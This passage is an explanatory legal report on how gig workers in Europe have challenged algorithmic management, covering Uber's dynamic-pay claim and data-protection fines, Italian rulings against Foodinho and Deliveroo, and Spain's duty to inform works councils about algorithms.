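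Uber did not meet the demand, and WIE International filed its claim at the Amsterdam District Court on 2 September 2026. The claim covers everyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland or Romania. WIE International's sign-up page, *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, invites drivers from about 30 countries, so a driver in Spain could sign up without being covered by the claim.

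The foundation makes three arguments, according to the court's published extract from the summons:

1. Uber breaches Article 22 because its software sets each driver's pay and decides who is offered a trip, with no human involved and no exception that would allow it.
2. Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' data without a valid legal ground, which Article 6 GDPR requires for any use of personal data, and did not tell drivers enough about it.
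3. Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without the required safeguards between August 2021 and November 2023.

The 2023 Amsterdam appeal ruling on Uber's pricing supports the Article 22 argument. Uber can still argue that automated pricing is necessary for its contract with drivers, since no employee could set millions of fares by hand. The foundation might reply that a published formula based on time and distance could also supply the quick prices the contract needs.

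People are likely to dispute how far Uber tailors pay to individual drivers. Uber calls its European fares "not personalised", but Binns and colleagues quote its chief executive telling investors in 2024 about "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver". The remark was not specifically about Europe, and may refer more to which trips Uber offers a driver than to how much those trips pay.

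The training argument could affect other companies, because many train software on data they collected for another purpose. WIE International wants the court to order Uber to destroy the drivers' data it used for its dynamic models. This might not undo the training, since deleting the data does not change a model already trained on it.

### Money, and what the drivers must prove

The foundation also wants compensation for lost pay, distress and loss of control over personal data, and it asks Uber to hand over what it gained at the drivers' expense. Until 2020, a Dutch collective action could obtain only an order, a prohibition or a declaration that the defendant had broken the law, as Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues (2025) explain in an official evaluation of the new rules.

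The consultancy Oxera estimated drivers' losses for WIE International from trip data that drivers had obtained through access requests. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers earned less per hour and lost an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% earned less and lost an average of £5,337 a year. These averages exclude drivers who did not lose money, a slight majority in the Dutch data. Noovo Info's *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne* (2026), an agency report, gives the percentages as shares of all Dutch and British drivers, but they cover only the drivers whose data Oxera had. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* puts the inflation-adjusted hourly loss for affected drivers at £3.44 in the UK and €7.15 in the Netherlands.

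WIE International's *Participation Agreement*, the contract that drivers sign, defines lost pay as the difference between what a driver received and what they would have received without dynamic pay. Comparing pay before and after dynamic pay began cannot establish this on its own, because the court will need to estimate what drivers would have earned under the old system with the passengers, traffic and competition of later years. Uber might also argue that the breach caused drivers no financial loss because it could have paid the same amounts lawfully, for example by obtaining consent and offering human review. A finding that Uber broke Article 22 would therefore not guarantee compensation for lost pay.

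Innsworth Capital, a litigation funder, is paying for the case. Drivers pay nothing if they lose. If they win, Innsworth recovers its costs and receives up to 25% of each driver's compensation, or 22.5% for union members. A driver who receives £4,000 could owe a fee of £1,000, plus costs. The foundation will ask for Uber to pay the fee and costs, but otherwise they come out of the drivers' compensation. Drivers who withdraw after the filing still owe these sums on any compensation they receive. The funding makes a case of this size possible, but it gives Innsworth more reason to want a cash settlement than an explanation of the software. The agreement leaves the decision to settle to WIE International, which can refuse a settlement it considers too poor for drivers.

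Uber told Agence France-Presse that it "categorically" rejected the allegations, though it had not yet seen the claim. It said that drivers are completely free to accept or refuse trips, that they know the destination and pay in advance, and that its percentage has remained stable. Drivers' ability to refuse a trip after seeing the pay has some force against the complaint about pay, but less against the complaint about job allocation, because a driver cannot accept a trip that the software offered to somebody else.

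Dutch courts first pause a collective action for three months so that other organisations can file competing claims, according to Legal 500's *The Netherlands Class Actions*. For a claim filed on 2 September 2026, the pause lasts until early December. The court must then settle preliminary questions, including whether it has jurisdiction, before it considers whether Uber's pay system is lawful.

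## Complaints to data protection authorities

Drivers can complain to a data protection authority for free and have it investigate, whereas those who join the Amsterdam collective action depend on a litigation funder. More than 170 French Uber drivers filed a complaint in 2020, and by August 2026 it had led to three fines totalling almost €1.125 billion.

### How one driver's requests led to a collective complaint

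Brahim Ben Ali, from the outskirts of Lille, drove for Uber from 2015 to 2019. According to Swissinfo's *Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland*, he sometimes worked 60 to 70 hours a week for less than €6 an hour, and could not understand why other drivers earned more. He says the app drew drivers to areas with higher prices, but the higher prices were gone by the time they arrived. He asked Uber for all the data it held about him, but the company refused some of his requests and met others only in part.

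In 2019, Ben Ali and his union organised protests across France. Uber later disconnected him without explanation. He believed an algorithm had made the decision, but it could have been an employee, and he had no data to show which. He turned to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. He then met Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who had founded PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers obtain their data.

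The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed the collective complaint in June 2020 and eventually represented 172 drivers. *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), a PersonalData.IO press release, dates the complaint to 2019, perhaps because Ben Ali had already approached the CNIL himself.

Incomplete answers to access requests had been of little use to him as a driver, but they became evidence in a complaint because similar answers to many drivers suggest a fault in the company's procedure. The first fine was partly for Uber's handling of access requests.

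### From Paris to The Hague

The Dutch authority led the case because French drivers have their contracts with Uber B.V. in Amsterdam.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024), the decision imposing the second fine, shows how long each step took. The Ligue added to its complaint on 29 September 2020, and the CNIL forwarded the addition to the Netherlands on 11 January 2021. On 16 April 2021, ten months after the original complaint, the Dutch authority told Uber that it had opened an investigation into data transfers.

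| Decision | Fine | Subject | Time since the June 2020 complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | €10 million | Access requests and the privacy statement | 3 years 6 months |
| 22 July 2024 | €290 million | Transfers of drivers' data to the United States | 4 years 1 month |
| 17 August 2026 | €824.99 million | Automated deactivations and poor information about them | 6 years 2 months |

The investigators took two years to send Uber their report on data transfers, and the authority took another 15 months to decide on the fine. Uber used part of that time to respond in writing and at a hearing. The case on access requests took 17 months from report to decision, and the authority also had to submit a draft to its European counterparts. A company facing a large fine should have the chance to answer, and a decision made without these steps might not survive an appeal, but the steps explain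 only part of the delay.

The 2024 fine concerned transfers of drivers' data to the United States, which drivers could hardly have noticed. The GDPR allows a company to send personal data outside Europe only if the data remain properly protected. In July 2020, the CJEU struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for such transfers, and the Ligue raised the issue two months later. Uber kept drivers' data, including identity documents and, in some countries, criminal and health records, on American servers. Even an access request made through the app went to those servers. According to the Library of Congress (2024), the authority found the transfers "systematic, repetitive, and continuous" and not necessary for the drivers' contracts, so no exception applied. The authority's decision protected drivers' privacy but did not help them contest a deactivation.

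### Which deactivations the authority found unlawful

The August 2026 decision addressed the drivers' main grievance. CNIL reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and the permanent deactivations affected drivers whose ratings stayed low.

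According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the software suspected some drivers of taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and others of accepting trips they did not intend to complete, and treated both as fraud. A detour or an uncompleted trip could have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road or a passenger who never appeared. An employee who looked at the trip, or asked the driver, might have found the explanation before the driver lost any income.

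Ratings can be just as misleading. According to the 2024 decision, an average below 4.5 out of 5 could formerly lead to exclusion. Suppose a driver has an average of 4.52 over 500 ratings. If three passengers had given one star instead of five, perhaps because of traffic or prejudice, the average would be 4.496. Software that applied the threshold mechanically would then treat the driver differently, and could not determine whether the three low ratings were fair.

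The authority disagreed with the Amsterdam District Court's 2021 view that temporary blocks affected drivers too little for Article 22 to apply. It considered it important that a blocked driver cannot accept trips or earn money. Its findings do not cover permanent closures for fraud, which were the subject of the Amsterdam court cases, so it did not contradict Uber's claim that its risk team reviewed those closures.

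The authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about automated decision-making. Uber's privacy notice mentioned automated deactivations for fraud for at least part of this period, so the problem was probably a lack of detail. A driver who knew the rating threshold could have watched their average and disputed unfair reviews before losing the account. According to Newman's *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* (2026), the authority also found that drivers were told too little about why they had been deactivated to understand and challenge the decision properly.

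### Uber's defence

Uber said it strongly disagreed with the decision and appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. The length of a suspension matters legally because twenty minutes might not affect a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, while two weeks almost certainly would. Uber's records should show how long the suspensions lasted, but neither side has published the figures. An average would not be enough, because a few drivers could have waited weeks even if most got their accounts back the same day.

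Uber also denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports a weaker statement, that Uber "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. The flat denial is probably the more accurate account of what Uber said, because Reuters had spoken to Uber directly and Gore-Langton quotes Reuters. The appeal court will have to decide whether employees took part in these decisions and, if so, whether their role was real.

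Uber called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Divided among those drivers, the fine would be about €6.5 million each. But the count of 126 covers only one of the years in question and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. PPC Land (2026) reports that the authority has not published the total number of drivers affected.

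The fine also depended more on the company's size than on the number of drivers. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion, and the authority imposed 46% of that. Using company size makes sense as a deterrent, since a fine based on 126 drivers' lost earnings would matter little to Uber, but it makes the amount a poor measure of the harm the drivers suffered. The delay probably increased the fine, because Uber grew considerably while the case was open.

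Uber told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", as ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) reports. The authority agrees that the violations have ended, but it is unclear why. Uber had faced lawsuits over deactivations since 2020 and had known of the Dutch investigation into its data transfers since April 2021, so either could have contributed. It is also unclear what changed. Uber may now have an employee check each case before a suspension, or it may have stopped suspending drivers for some of the old reasons.

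### What investigators could establish that drivers could not

An access request covers one driver's data, while an authority can ask how a procedure works for all drivers. In the transfers case, the Dutch investigators asked Uber for information in July 2021, and a month later Uber gave them its records of how it processed drivers' data. They also obtained the agreements that divided responsibility among Uber's Dutch, American and French companies. Article 30 GDPR requires companies to show their processing records to an authority on request, but gives drivers no right to see them.

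In deactivation cases, an authority can use the same powers to demand the software's rules and the logs for thousands of accounts. An investigator could use the logs to rule out human review if accounts closed within seconds of a rating falling below the threshold and no employee had opened the files. A driver sees only that the account has closed. Even 172 drivers who pooled their files would struggle to prove that nobody at Uber had reviewed their cases.

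Uber had already conceded in Amsterdam that temporary blocks for suspected fraud were automatic, so on that point the authority mainly had to decide whether their effects were serious enough. The finding on low ratings probably required more investigation, because the Amsterdam deactivation cases had been about fraud.

Because the authority found no human intervention, it did not need to decide how thorough a review must be, which had been the central question in the Amsterdam appeal. The decision therefore offers little guidance to a company whose employees glance at each case before approving it. The authority has been working on guidance about such reviews since March 2025. PPC Land reports that its draft would require reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to do so when warranted.

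### What the complainants received

The three fines come to more than €6.5 million per complainant, but such fines go to the Dutch state. The CNIL notified the drivers of the outcome. Those who still drove for Uber could benefit from a better access request form and the end of the automated deactivations. There is no sign that any driver got an account back or received compensation through the complaint.

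A driver may not be able to tell from the decision whether their own deactivation was unlawful. The authority made findings about types of deactivation, and a driver who never learned why Uber closed their account cannot know whether those findings cover it. Uber disconnected Ben Ali in 2019, during the period that the authority examined. The finding could support his claim if the reason was a low rating, but not if an employee removed him for some other reason.

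Dehaye told Reuters that PersonalData.IO was preparing a class action to seek compensation. The authority's decision would be strong evidence of a breach, but, as in the claim over dynamic pay, drivers would still have to prove their losses. Uber could argue that an employee would have suspended the drivers anyway. To answer that, a driver would need the trip records and reviews behind the suspension, which Uber may have deleted.

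Some claims may also be too late. French and Dutch law generally allow five years from when a person knew, or in France should have known, enough to bring a claim. For a driver deactivated in 2019, that period could have ended in 2024, two years before the authority's decision. The driver might argue that they could not have known that software had decided to deactivate them, or that they had taken a legal step that stopped the period from running. Courts could accept either argument, but drivers would not have needed them if the authority had decided in 2022.

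The appeal adds to the delay, and Newman reports that exhausting every stage could take several years. PPC Land reports that Uber is also still contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines. Dutch data protection law suspends a fine while an objection or appeal is pending, so Uber may not have had to pay any of the three. PPC Land also cites a May 2026 analysis that found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced up to then had been challenged or overturned. Some of those fines may well survive, but the figure is a reason not to treat the €824.99 million as settled.

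The four drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam in October 2020 got an appeal ruling on automated decisions two and a half years later. The French drivers waited more than six years for a comparable finding. Both routes are too slow for a driver who needs an account back within a month. But the French drivers did not have to pay for a lawsuit or prove how Uber's software worked, and the decision in their case covers Uber's practices across Europe.

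Fines are rare. According to European Data Protection Board statistics that PPC Land cites, the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. An authority can resolve a complaint without a fine, so this figure doesn't measure how often complaints succeed. But the French drivers had the support of a union, a human rights organisation and a data specialist, and a driver who complains alone should not expect the same result.

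### Faster decisions in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted sooner against food delivery companies and relied more on corrective orders. Its inspectors visited Deliveroo's Italian company and Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, in the summer of 2019. The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021 and Deliveroo €2.5 million the following month. It treated the Italian companies as responsible for their riders' data, so it could decide both cases itself. This probably saved time compared with the Uber case, in which the French authority had to hand over the file.

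Foodinho gave each of its roughly 19,000 riders a score, based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants. Riders with higher scores could book shifts earlier. The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system or ensured that its results were accurate, and had no procedure for riders to reach a human or contest a decision. It ordered Foodinho to create such a procedure, to check the system regularly for errors, and to prevent discriminatory use of the feedback. Foodinho had 60 days to begin correcting the breaches and another 90 to finish changing its algorithms.

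Deliveroo had about 8,000 riders in Italy. The Garante objected to the company's opaque systems for booking shifts and assigning orders, and to the amount of data it collected. The app recorded a rider's location every 12 seconds, and Deliveroo kept the routes for six months. The Garante set similar deadlines for changes. Deliveroo had already stopped using the booking system in November 2020, so the decision cannot have caused that change. It is unclear whether Deliveroo made all the other changes.

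Foodinho challenged its fine, and a Milan court annulled it as excessive. In September 2023, Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned that judgment. By then, the Garante was investigating Foodinho again. In October 2022, the rider Sebastian Galassi had died after a collision during a delivery in Florence, and the company had then sent his account a standard message saying that the account was being deactivated for breach of the terms.

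In November 2024, the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million in a case that covered more than 35,000 riders. It found that the company still used automated systems to score riders and assign orders without giving riders proper means to obtain human intervention or contest the results. These were among the safeguards it had ordered in 2021, so Foodinho had either not introduced them or not made them work. The Garante also found that the app had sent riders' locations to other companies, even when riders were not using it. This is consistent with what Tracking Exposed had detected in the app's traffic.

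This time, the Garante ordered Foodinho to rewrite its deactivation messages and use trained staff to review automated decisions. It also banned the company from using facial recognition to check riders' identities. Whether riders can now get a wrong score corrected depends on how Foodinho carries out these orders, and it is unclear how far it has done so.

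## Spain's duty to inform works councils about algorithms

In Spain, employee representatives can ask a company how it uses software to manage staff, without waiting for a data protection authority to investigate. Article 64.4(d) of the Workers' Statute, the country's main employment law, entitles the works council to know the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms or artificial intelligence systems that affect decisions on working conditions, hiring and keeping a job. This right dates from 2021, but there is no known case in which it led to a decision about a worker being reversed.

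### A general duty in a law about couriers

The government created the duty through Royal Decree-Law 9/2021 of 11 May 2021, which parliament replaced that September with Law 12/2021. The decree, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2021), made two changes to the Workers' Statute. The first, a presumption that couriers for delivery platforms are employees, gave the law its common name, the Rider Law. The second, the duty to inform, also covers employers outside delivery, such as a supermarket whose software plans shifts or a bank whose software ranks job applicants. Eurofound's *Spain* (2023), a database entry on the law, lists no minimum company size.

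Opponents attacked this breadth in a constitutional challenge. They called it "extravagant" for a law about one sector to impose a duty on every company (BOE, 2023), and argued that the duty was unrelated to the urgent situation that had justified legislating by decree. The duty remains in force.

Companies must give this information to elected representatives. Employees can elect a works council in workplaces with at least 50 employees, and staff delegates with the same rights in smaller ones, but those in workplaces with fewer than six employees cannot elect anyone. Union delegates who do not sit on the council also have the right to the information, according to *Algoritmos e inteligencia artificial frente a libertad sindical* (López Cumbre, 2025), a law firm's note by a labour law professor. Workers without representatives must rely on the GDPR. The legal scholar Anna Ginès i Fabrellas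 called the lack of an equivalent right for individual workers a missed opportunity, as de la Iglesia Aza (2025) recounts in *El control del poder del algoritmo en el ámbito laboral*.

### What the company has to explain

The statute does not define "parameters, rules and instructions". Galdon Clavell and colleagues propose definitions in their 2022 guide for the Labour Ministry, using the example of software that ranks job applicants. Its variables are the facts it uses, such as experience and education. Its parameters are the weights it gives them, such as 40% for experience and 20% for education. The rules and instructions are the steps that turn these into a decision, such as which applicants to exclude and how to rank the rest. If the software learned its rules from data, the company must disclose those rules as well.

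The guide's list of what representatives should receive is much longer than the statute's three words suggest. It includes:

- the product's name, its supplier and any changes the company made to it
- how far a person can depart from the software's result
- the training data and the patterns found in them
- error rates, where the software sorts people into profiles
- the results of any audits or impact assessments
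- the effects on equality between women and men.

Companies should provide this information before they start using the software and again whenever they change its variables or weights. They must explain it in terms that people without technical training can understand. They do not have to hand over the source code, and they have no general duty to negotiate over the algorithm.

In two cases, a company must consult employee representatives as well as inform them. A company planning mass redundancies must already hold talks with representatives, so if software selects who loses their job, the talks should cover the software. A company must also consult representatives before it introduces new systems for organising or monitoring work. They may issue a report on the plan, but they cannot veto it.

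The guide does not bind courts. A company could accept that it owes the council the weights and still dispute that "instructions" includes training data. There has been confusion even about source code. *An incomplete double movement* (Vieira, 2025), a study of the Rider Law's effects, describes the law as giving representatives access to the code on request, although the statute does not mention code and the guide rejects that reading.

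### The agreement at Just Eat

The statute sets a minimum, and unions can bargain for more. In December 2021, the delivery company Just Eat signed a collective agreement in Spain with CCOO and UGT, the country's two main union confederations. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, Article 68 of the agreement guarantees human supervision of algorithms and bans the use of data that could lead to discrimination, such as sex and nationality. Representatives can also ask for the person who supervises the algorithm to appear before them and answer questions.

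Vieira reports that the agreement also provided for a joint commission of company and union members to audit every operation that algorithms ran or influenced. A union representative compared it to workplace health and safety committees. Such a commission could have inspected the system itself, which otherwise usually requires a court or a regulator.

Few other agreements for platform workers deal with the subject. Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer found collective agreements to analyse in three of GDPoweR's five countries, Austria, France and Spain. The Spanish ones covered Just Eat and the companies that supply drivers to ride-hailing platforms. Most agreements across the three countries did not regulate how platforms use workers' data, and they had done little to raise incomes. Uber and a Belgian union had also reached an agreement but had not published it. Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer think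 some of the more innovative agreements could serve as models elsewhere, but the parties at Just Eat did not put the most ambitious part of their agreement into effect.

### Eighteen months among couriers

Vieira studied couriers in Spain from July 2022 to January 2024. He spent 66 hours observing them at meeting points in Barcelona, Madrid and Valencia, followed seven social media groups, and interviewed 21 couriers, six dispatchers, seven union leaders and two labour inspectors. He spoke to many of them twice, near the start and end of the period. The couriers worked for Just Eat or for contractors of Uber Eats, the two platforms in the study that had hired couriers as employees. Vieira found the couriers partly through one another, so their complaints may not be typical. His evidence on the duty to inform is stronger because it comes from the union leaders and inspectors who would have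 used or enforced that duty.

By January 2024, a month after the agreement's original term ended, Just Eat and the unions had still not formed the joint commission. Representatives of both unions said the company had taken no steps to set it up, but admitted that they had not pressed the matter because they had more urgent problems and lacked the technical knowledge to assess an algorithm. At Uber Eats, no union had asked for information about the software. One representative gave priority to "concrete issues such as working equipment and flawed payslips".

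That choice is understandable, because a wrong payslip costs a courier money this month and the union knows how to get it corrected. But some of the couriers' other grievances depended on the software. Uber Eats expected them to deliver an average of at least two orders an hour, refuse none without good reason, and hand over each order within seven minutes of arriving near the customer. Missing a target could bring a "strike", often with a deduction from pay, and several strikes could lead to dismissal. Couriers could not control how many orders the software sent them. A union that knew how the software distributed orders could have argued that the company was punishing couriers for how its own software allocated the work.

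Uber Eats' use of contractors created a further difficulty because these contractors, known as fleets, employed the couriers and so owed the information to the couriers' representatives. The fleets' dispatchers told Vieira that Uber Eats' algorithm assigned the orders and that they did not know its criteria. Uber Eats had the information but was not the employer. The SCHUFA case involved a similar division between the lender and the credit agency. A fleet's works council can ask for the name of the software and its supplier, but the fleet cannot explain rules that Uber Eats has not shared with it.

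### Why Glovo's riders had no works council

Glovo continued to treat its Spanish riders as self-employed after the Rider Law took effect in August 2021, although the Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that one of them was an employee. Self-employed riders could not vote in works council elections or stand as candidates. Glovo's office staff could elect a council, but it would represent only them. Glovo therefore had nobody it had to explain its rider-management software to.

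The riders still had their rights under the GDPR, but Glovo told GDPoweR's participants that Article 22 did not apply. That argument would not have excused Glovo from informing a works council, because the Spanish duty also covers software that only helps a manager decide.

Glovo's choice may also have reduced the number of couriers at other companies who could benefit from the duty. At the end of 2022, Uber Eats went back to using some self-employed couriers and ended its contracts with several fleets. According to Vieira, it did so because it saw a major competitor's refusal to comply with the Rider Law as unlawful competition. The competitor was probably Glovo.

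In December 2024, after years of fines and lawsuits over its riders' status, Glovo announced that it would employ them, which it did in 2025. Its riders can now elect representatives, who can demand the parameters and rules that Glovo previously did not have to explain to anyone. But they will have a works council only if somebody organises an election among people who work alone across a city and often leave within months. Vieira estimated that more than half of Just Eat's couriers in big cities left each year. *Algoritmos, plataformas digitales y negociación colectiva* (2025), an article on bargaining in platform companies, points out that representatives also have to adapt to employers that often have little physical presence. It is unclear whether Glovo's riders have used the duty since the change. The Labour Ministry (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social) is preparing a new law on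 platform work, according to its document on the plan.

### Little enforcement by inspectors

Representatives who get no answer can complain to the Labour and Social Security Inspectorate. One of its officials told Vieira in 2022 that it had received no complaints about the duty and that staff had no instructions or training on it. "I wouldn't know what to do", the official said. At the end of the study, a second official said that nothing had changed and that inspectors could not tell whether the information a company gave them was accurate.

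The Inspectorate has since promised, in its plan for 2025 to 2027, to pay special attention to discriminatory bias where AI determines or influences a company's decisions, and to seek technical help from other public bodies, according to de la Iglesia Aza. This might help workers harmed by a biased system, but it does not commit the Inspectorate to checking whether companies have informed their works councils. The plan's commitments also depend on the money available each year (BOE, 2025).

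The fines for failing to inform employee representatives are small, ranging from €751 to €7,500 according to López Cumbre. The maximum is less than two days of the daily penalty that the Amsterdam court imposed on Uber for withholding an explanation. A large company that wants to keep its system secret therefore has little financial reason to comply, though it may care more about a public ruling that it violated a union's rights.

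No survey appears to have measured how many Spanish companies comply. A company that does not think of its scheduling program as an algorithm will not tell the works council about it, and two European surveys that de la Iglesia Aza cites suggest that many companies may not recognise that they use algorithmic management. In one, about 42% of workers may already have been subject to it, while in the other only 14.5% of companies said they used it. Much of the gap could be because one figure counts workers and the other counts companies, and large companies, which employ many people, are more likely to use such software.

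Unions have had to start by asking whether companies use algorithms at all. The first question in *Requerimiento legal para la petición de información sobre el uso laboral* (2025), a model letter for works councils and union branches, is whether the company uses algorithms or AI to make decisions about work, wholly or in part. Representatives would already know this if companies were following the guide.

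### The contact-centre ruling

Court rulings on the duty are also rare. De la Iglesia Aza searched Spanish legal databases for cases on algorithms and transparency and found very few, especially after she excluded disputes over whether platform workers were employees. The Audiencia Nacional, a court that hears labour disputes extending across several regions, issued the most important ruling on 4 July 2025.

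The union CGT had asked a large contact-centre company how its software assigned variable days off to staff on rotating shifts. The company refused to explain and denied using an algorithm for this, but the court found that it did use one. The court held that a union's freedom to act includes the right to receive the information that an employer must give workers' representatives, including information about algorithms. The company had therefore violated a fundamental right by withholding it. The court ordered the company to end the violation, hand over the information and pay CGT €6,500 in damages.

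Treating the matter as a fundamental right made it easier for the union to prove its case. A union has to present indications of a violation that go beyond suspicion, and the company must then justify what it did. López Cumbre also cites an earlier judgment of the same court, which held that the company must show it delivered the information, because a union cannot prove that it never received a document. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam, by contrast, bore the burden of proof. Even so, a Spanish union still has to find some sign that the software exists, which can be difficult if the company denies it and only managers see the program.

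The court found a breach and gave the union a remedy, but it did not change any employee's days off. For that, CGT would have to study the rules, find a fault in them, and persuade the company or another court to change them. It is unclear whether the company appealed, what it eventually disclosed, or whether anyone's shifts changed as a result.

In another case that de la Iglesia Aza found, a worker did benefit from knowing what an algorithm had decided. A public company in Galicia usually promoted the candidate whom its automated skills system ranked first, but it once passed over the top candidate because she had previously been released from her normal work for union duties. In May 2023, the High Court of Justice of Galicia held that departing from the system's result without good reason was discrimination. De la Iglesia Aza does not connect the case with Article 64.4(d). The case depended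 on one person's result, which the duty to inform does not cover, and a person, not the algorithm, made the unfair decision.

### The Palermo ruling against Glovo's Italian company

In 2023, a court in Palermo ordered Foodinho to inform unions about the automated systems that managed its riders. The unions relied on an Italian decree of June 2022, which required employers to disclose the automated systems they used to manage workers. As in the contact-centre case in Spain, the court treated a failure to inform as a violation of the unions' own rights.

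The Italian rules avoided two of the obstacles that Glovo's riders faced in Spain. They covered some self-employed people whose work a company organises, so the unions did not first have to win employee status for every rider. Where a workplace had no representatives, the company had to inform the local branches of the leading unions, so riders did not have to elect anyone before a union could ask for information on their behalf.

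In other respects the Spanish duty is now stronger than Italy's. In May 2023, Italy limited its duty to fully automated systems and exempted those protected by trade secrecy. An Italian company can therefore argue, as Uber did in Amsterdam, that a person makes the final decision. It is unclear what the unions in Palermo did with the information they obtained, or whether it helped any rider get a decision changed.

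### Is a collective right more useful than an individual one?

Suppose the contact-centre software gives first choice of days off to the employees with the fewest absences in the past six months. An employee who learns this after losing a free weekend may find that the company wrongly recorded one of her absences, and have it corrected. A works council that sees the rule can object that it penalises employees who are pregnant or chronically ill. If the company agrees to stop counting medical absences, all of those employees benefit, including those who would never have made an access request.

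The collective right also avoids some of the problems that individual drivers faced. Works council members have some legal protection against retaliation, and a council can compare the company's statements from year to year, which a courier who leaves after six months cannot do.

Article 64.4(d) appears to add to the GDPR, although De la Iglesia Aza thinks it mostly confirms what the GDPR already guaranteed. She notes that it covers more than the fully automated decisions in the GDPR's Article 22. The GDPR's right to an explanation also belongs to the person affected, and a works council cannot exercise it in its own name for the whole workforce.

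A more serious weakness is that the company can listen to the council's objection and still keep the rule. Without a duty to negotiate, representatives need some other source of pressure, such as a strike or a claim that the rule breaks discrimination law, so the information is most useful to unions that are already strong. At Just Eat, CCOO and UGT had enough bargaining power to win a written commitment to a joint commission, but then lacked the time and expertise to insist on it.

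Employers can also object on principle. López Cumbre contends that an algorithm is a tool for organising work, like any other method a company may choose, and that the company should not have to report on it separately. The council can already ask about the shifts or the redundancies themselves. This argument has some force when a program merely prints a rota that a manager has drawn up. It is much weaker when the program chooses who works on Sunday, because the program's rule is then the company's policy on shifts, and the council cannot discuss that policy without knowing it.

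Confidentiality limits what representatives can learn and share. Spanish law requires them to keep certain information secret and, in exceptional cases, lets a company withhold trade secrets whose disclosure could seriously harm it. In a legal study for its representatives, the union CCOO argues that a company cannot decide alone how much it must disclose. That seems right, since the CJEU took the same view of trade secrets in Dun & Bradstreet. But even a council that receives the algorithm's full rules may be unable to share them with a courier who needs them to contest a dismissal.

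Lack of expertise may be easier to remedy. CCOO's *Guía para la intervención sindical* acknowledges that unions find it hard to intervene because AI systems are complex and companies are secretive about them, and it offers representatives a practical tool. De la Iglesia Aza doubts that unions can ever afford enough specialists, and notes that the overburdened labour courts lack them too. She compares the problem to a fatal accident at work, where nobody expects the union to carry out the technical investigation, and proposes that an independent public body examine the software.

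A description of an algorithm's rules does not show how they work in practice, and this limit is the hardest to overcome. Under the guide, companies should report error rates and effects on equality, but they produce these figures themselves, and the statute does not mention them. At Just Eat, couriers suspected that managers interfered with the supposedly automatic choice of where each person worked, sending favourites to districts with better tips. Vieira could not confirm this. Even a complete description of the software would not have settled the question, because it would leave out anything a manager did by hand. If Just Eat told the council that the choice was random, 50 couriers could pool their shift records to check whether the same few people kept getting the good districts.

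## Using other laws to obtain a remedy

Shift records might confirm the favouritism that Just Eat's couriers suspected, but favouritism is not usually illegal in itself. The couriers would need a law or collective agreement that forbids it. If they relied on a ban on discrimination against union members, for example, they would also need evidence that managers had passed over union members in particular.

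Data protection law has some standards of its own, such as the limits on automated decisions that helped three deactivated drivers in Amsterdam. But the GDPR does not set a minimum wage or list the acceptable reasons for ending a contract. A driver who wants lost pay or a job back usually also needs equality, employment or contract law. Each has its own rules on who must prove what, and these can affect the result more than how much information the company has disclosed.

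### Deliveroo's ranking of riders in Bologna

In December 2019, three Bologna branches of CGIL, an Italian union confederation, sued Deliveroo over how it ranked riders. The labour court's order of 31 December 2020, Tribunale di Bologna (2021), describes the system. Every Monday, riders booked work sessions for the following week. The 15% with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., the next 25% from 3 p.m., and everyone else from 5 p.m. One rider, Antonio Prisco, testified that he could book as many as 40 hours in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and only one or two in the third.

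Two figures determined a rider's group. "Reliability" fell if the rider booked a session but did not log in within the first 15 minutes. "Participation" measured how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, when demand was highest.

A rider who went on strike therefore lost that day's pay and risked losing future work. Riders had to be in the delivery zone to log in, so a striker could not protect their score from home. Cancelling the session well in advance would have protected the score, but it would also have let Deliveroo find a replacement, defeating the strike. Riders who were ill or caring for a sick child faced the same penalty.

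The unions argued that this was indirect discrimination, which means applying a rule to everyone that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Italian law protects "personal beliefs", and the court followed an earlier Court of Cassation ruling that these include union activity. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*, agrees with this reading but notes that some legal scholars do not think the protection covers strikes.

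### Why the unions did not need the formula

In discrimination cases, Italian law shifts part of the burden of proof to the company, much as Spanish law did in the contact-centre dispute. The claimant presents facts, such as statistics, that allow the court to presume discrimination. The company must then prove that it did not discriminate, or that its rule was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

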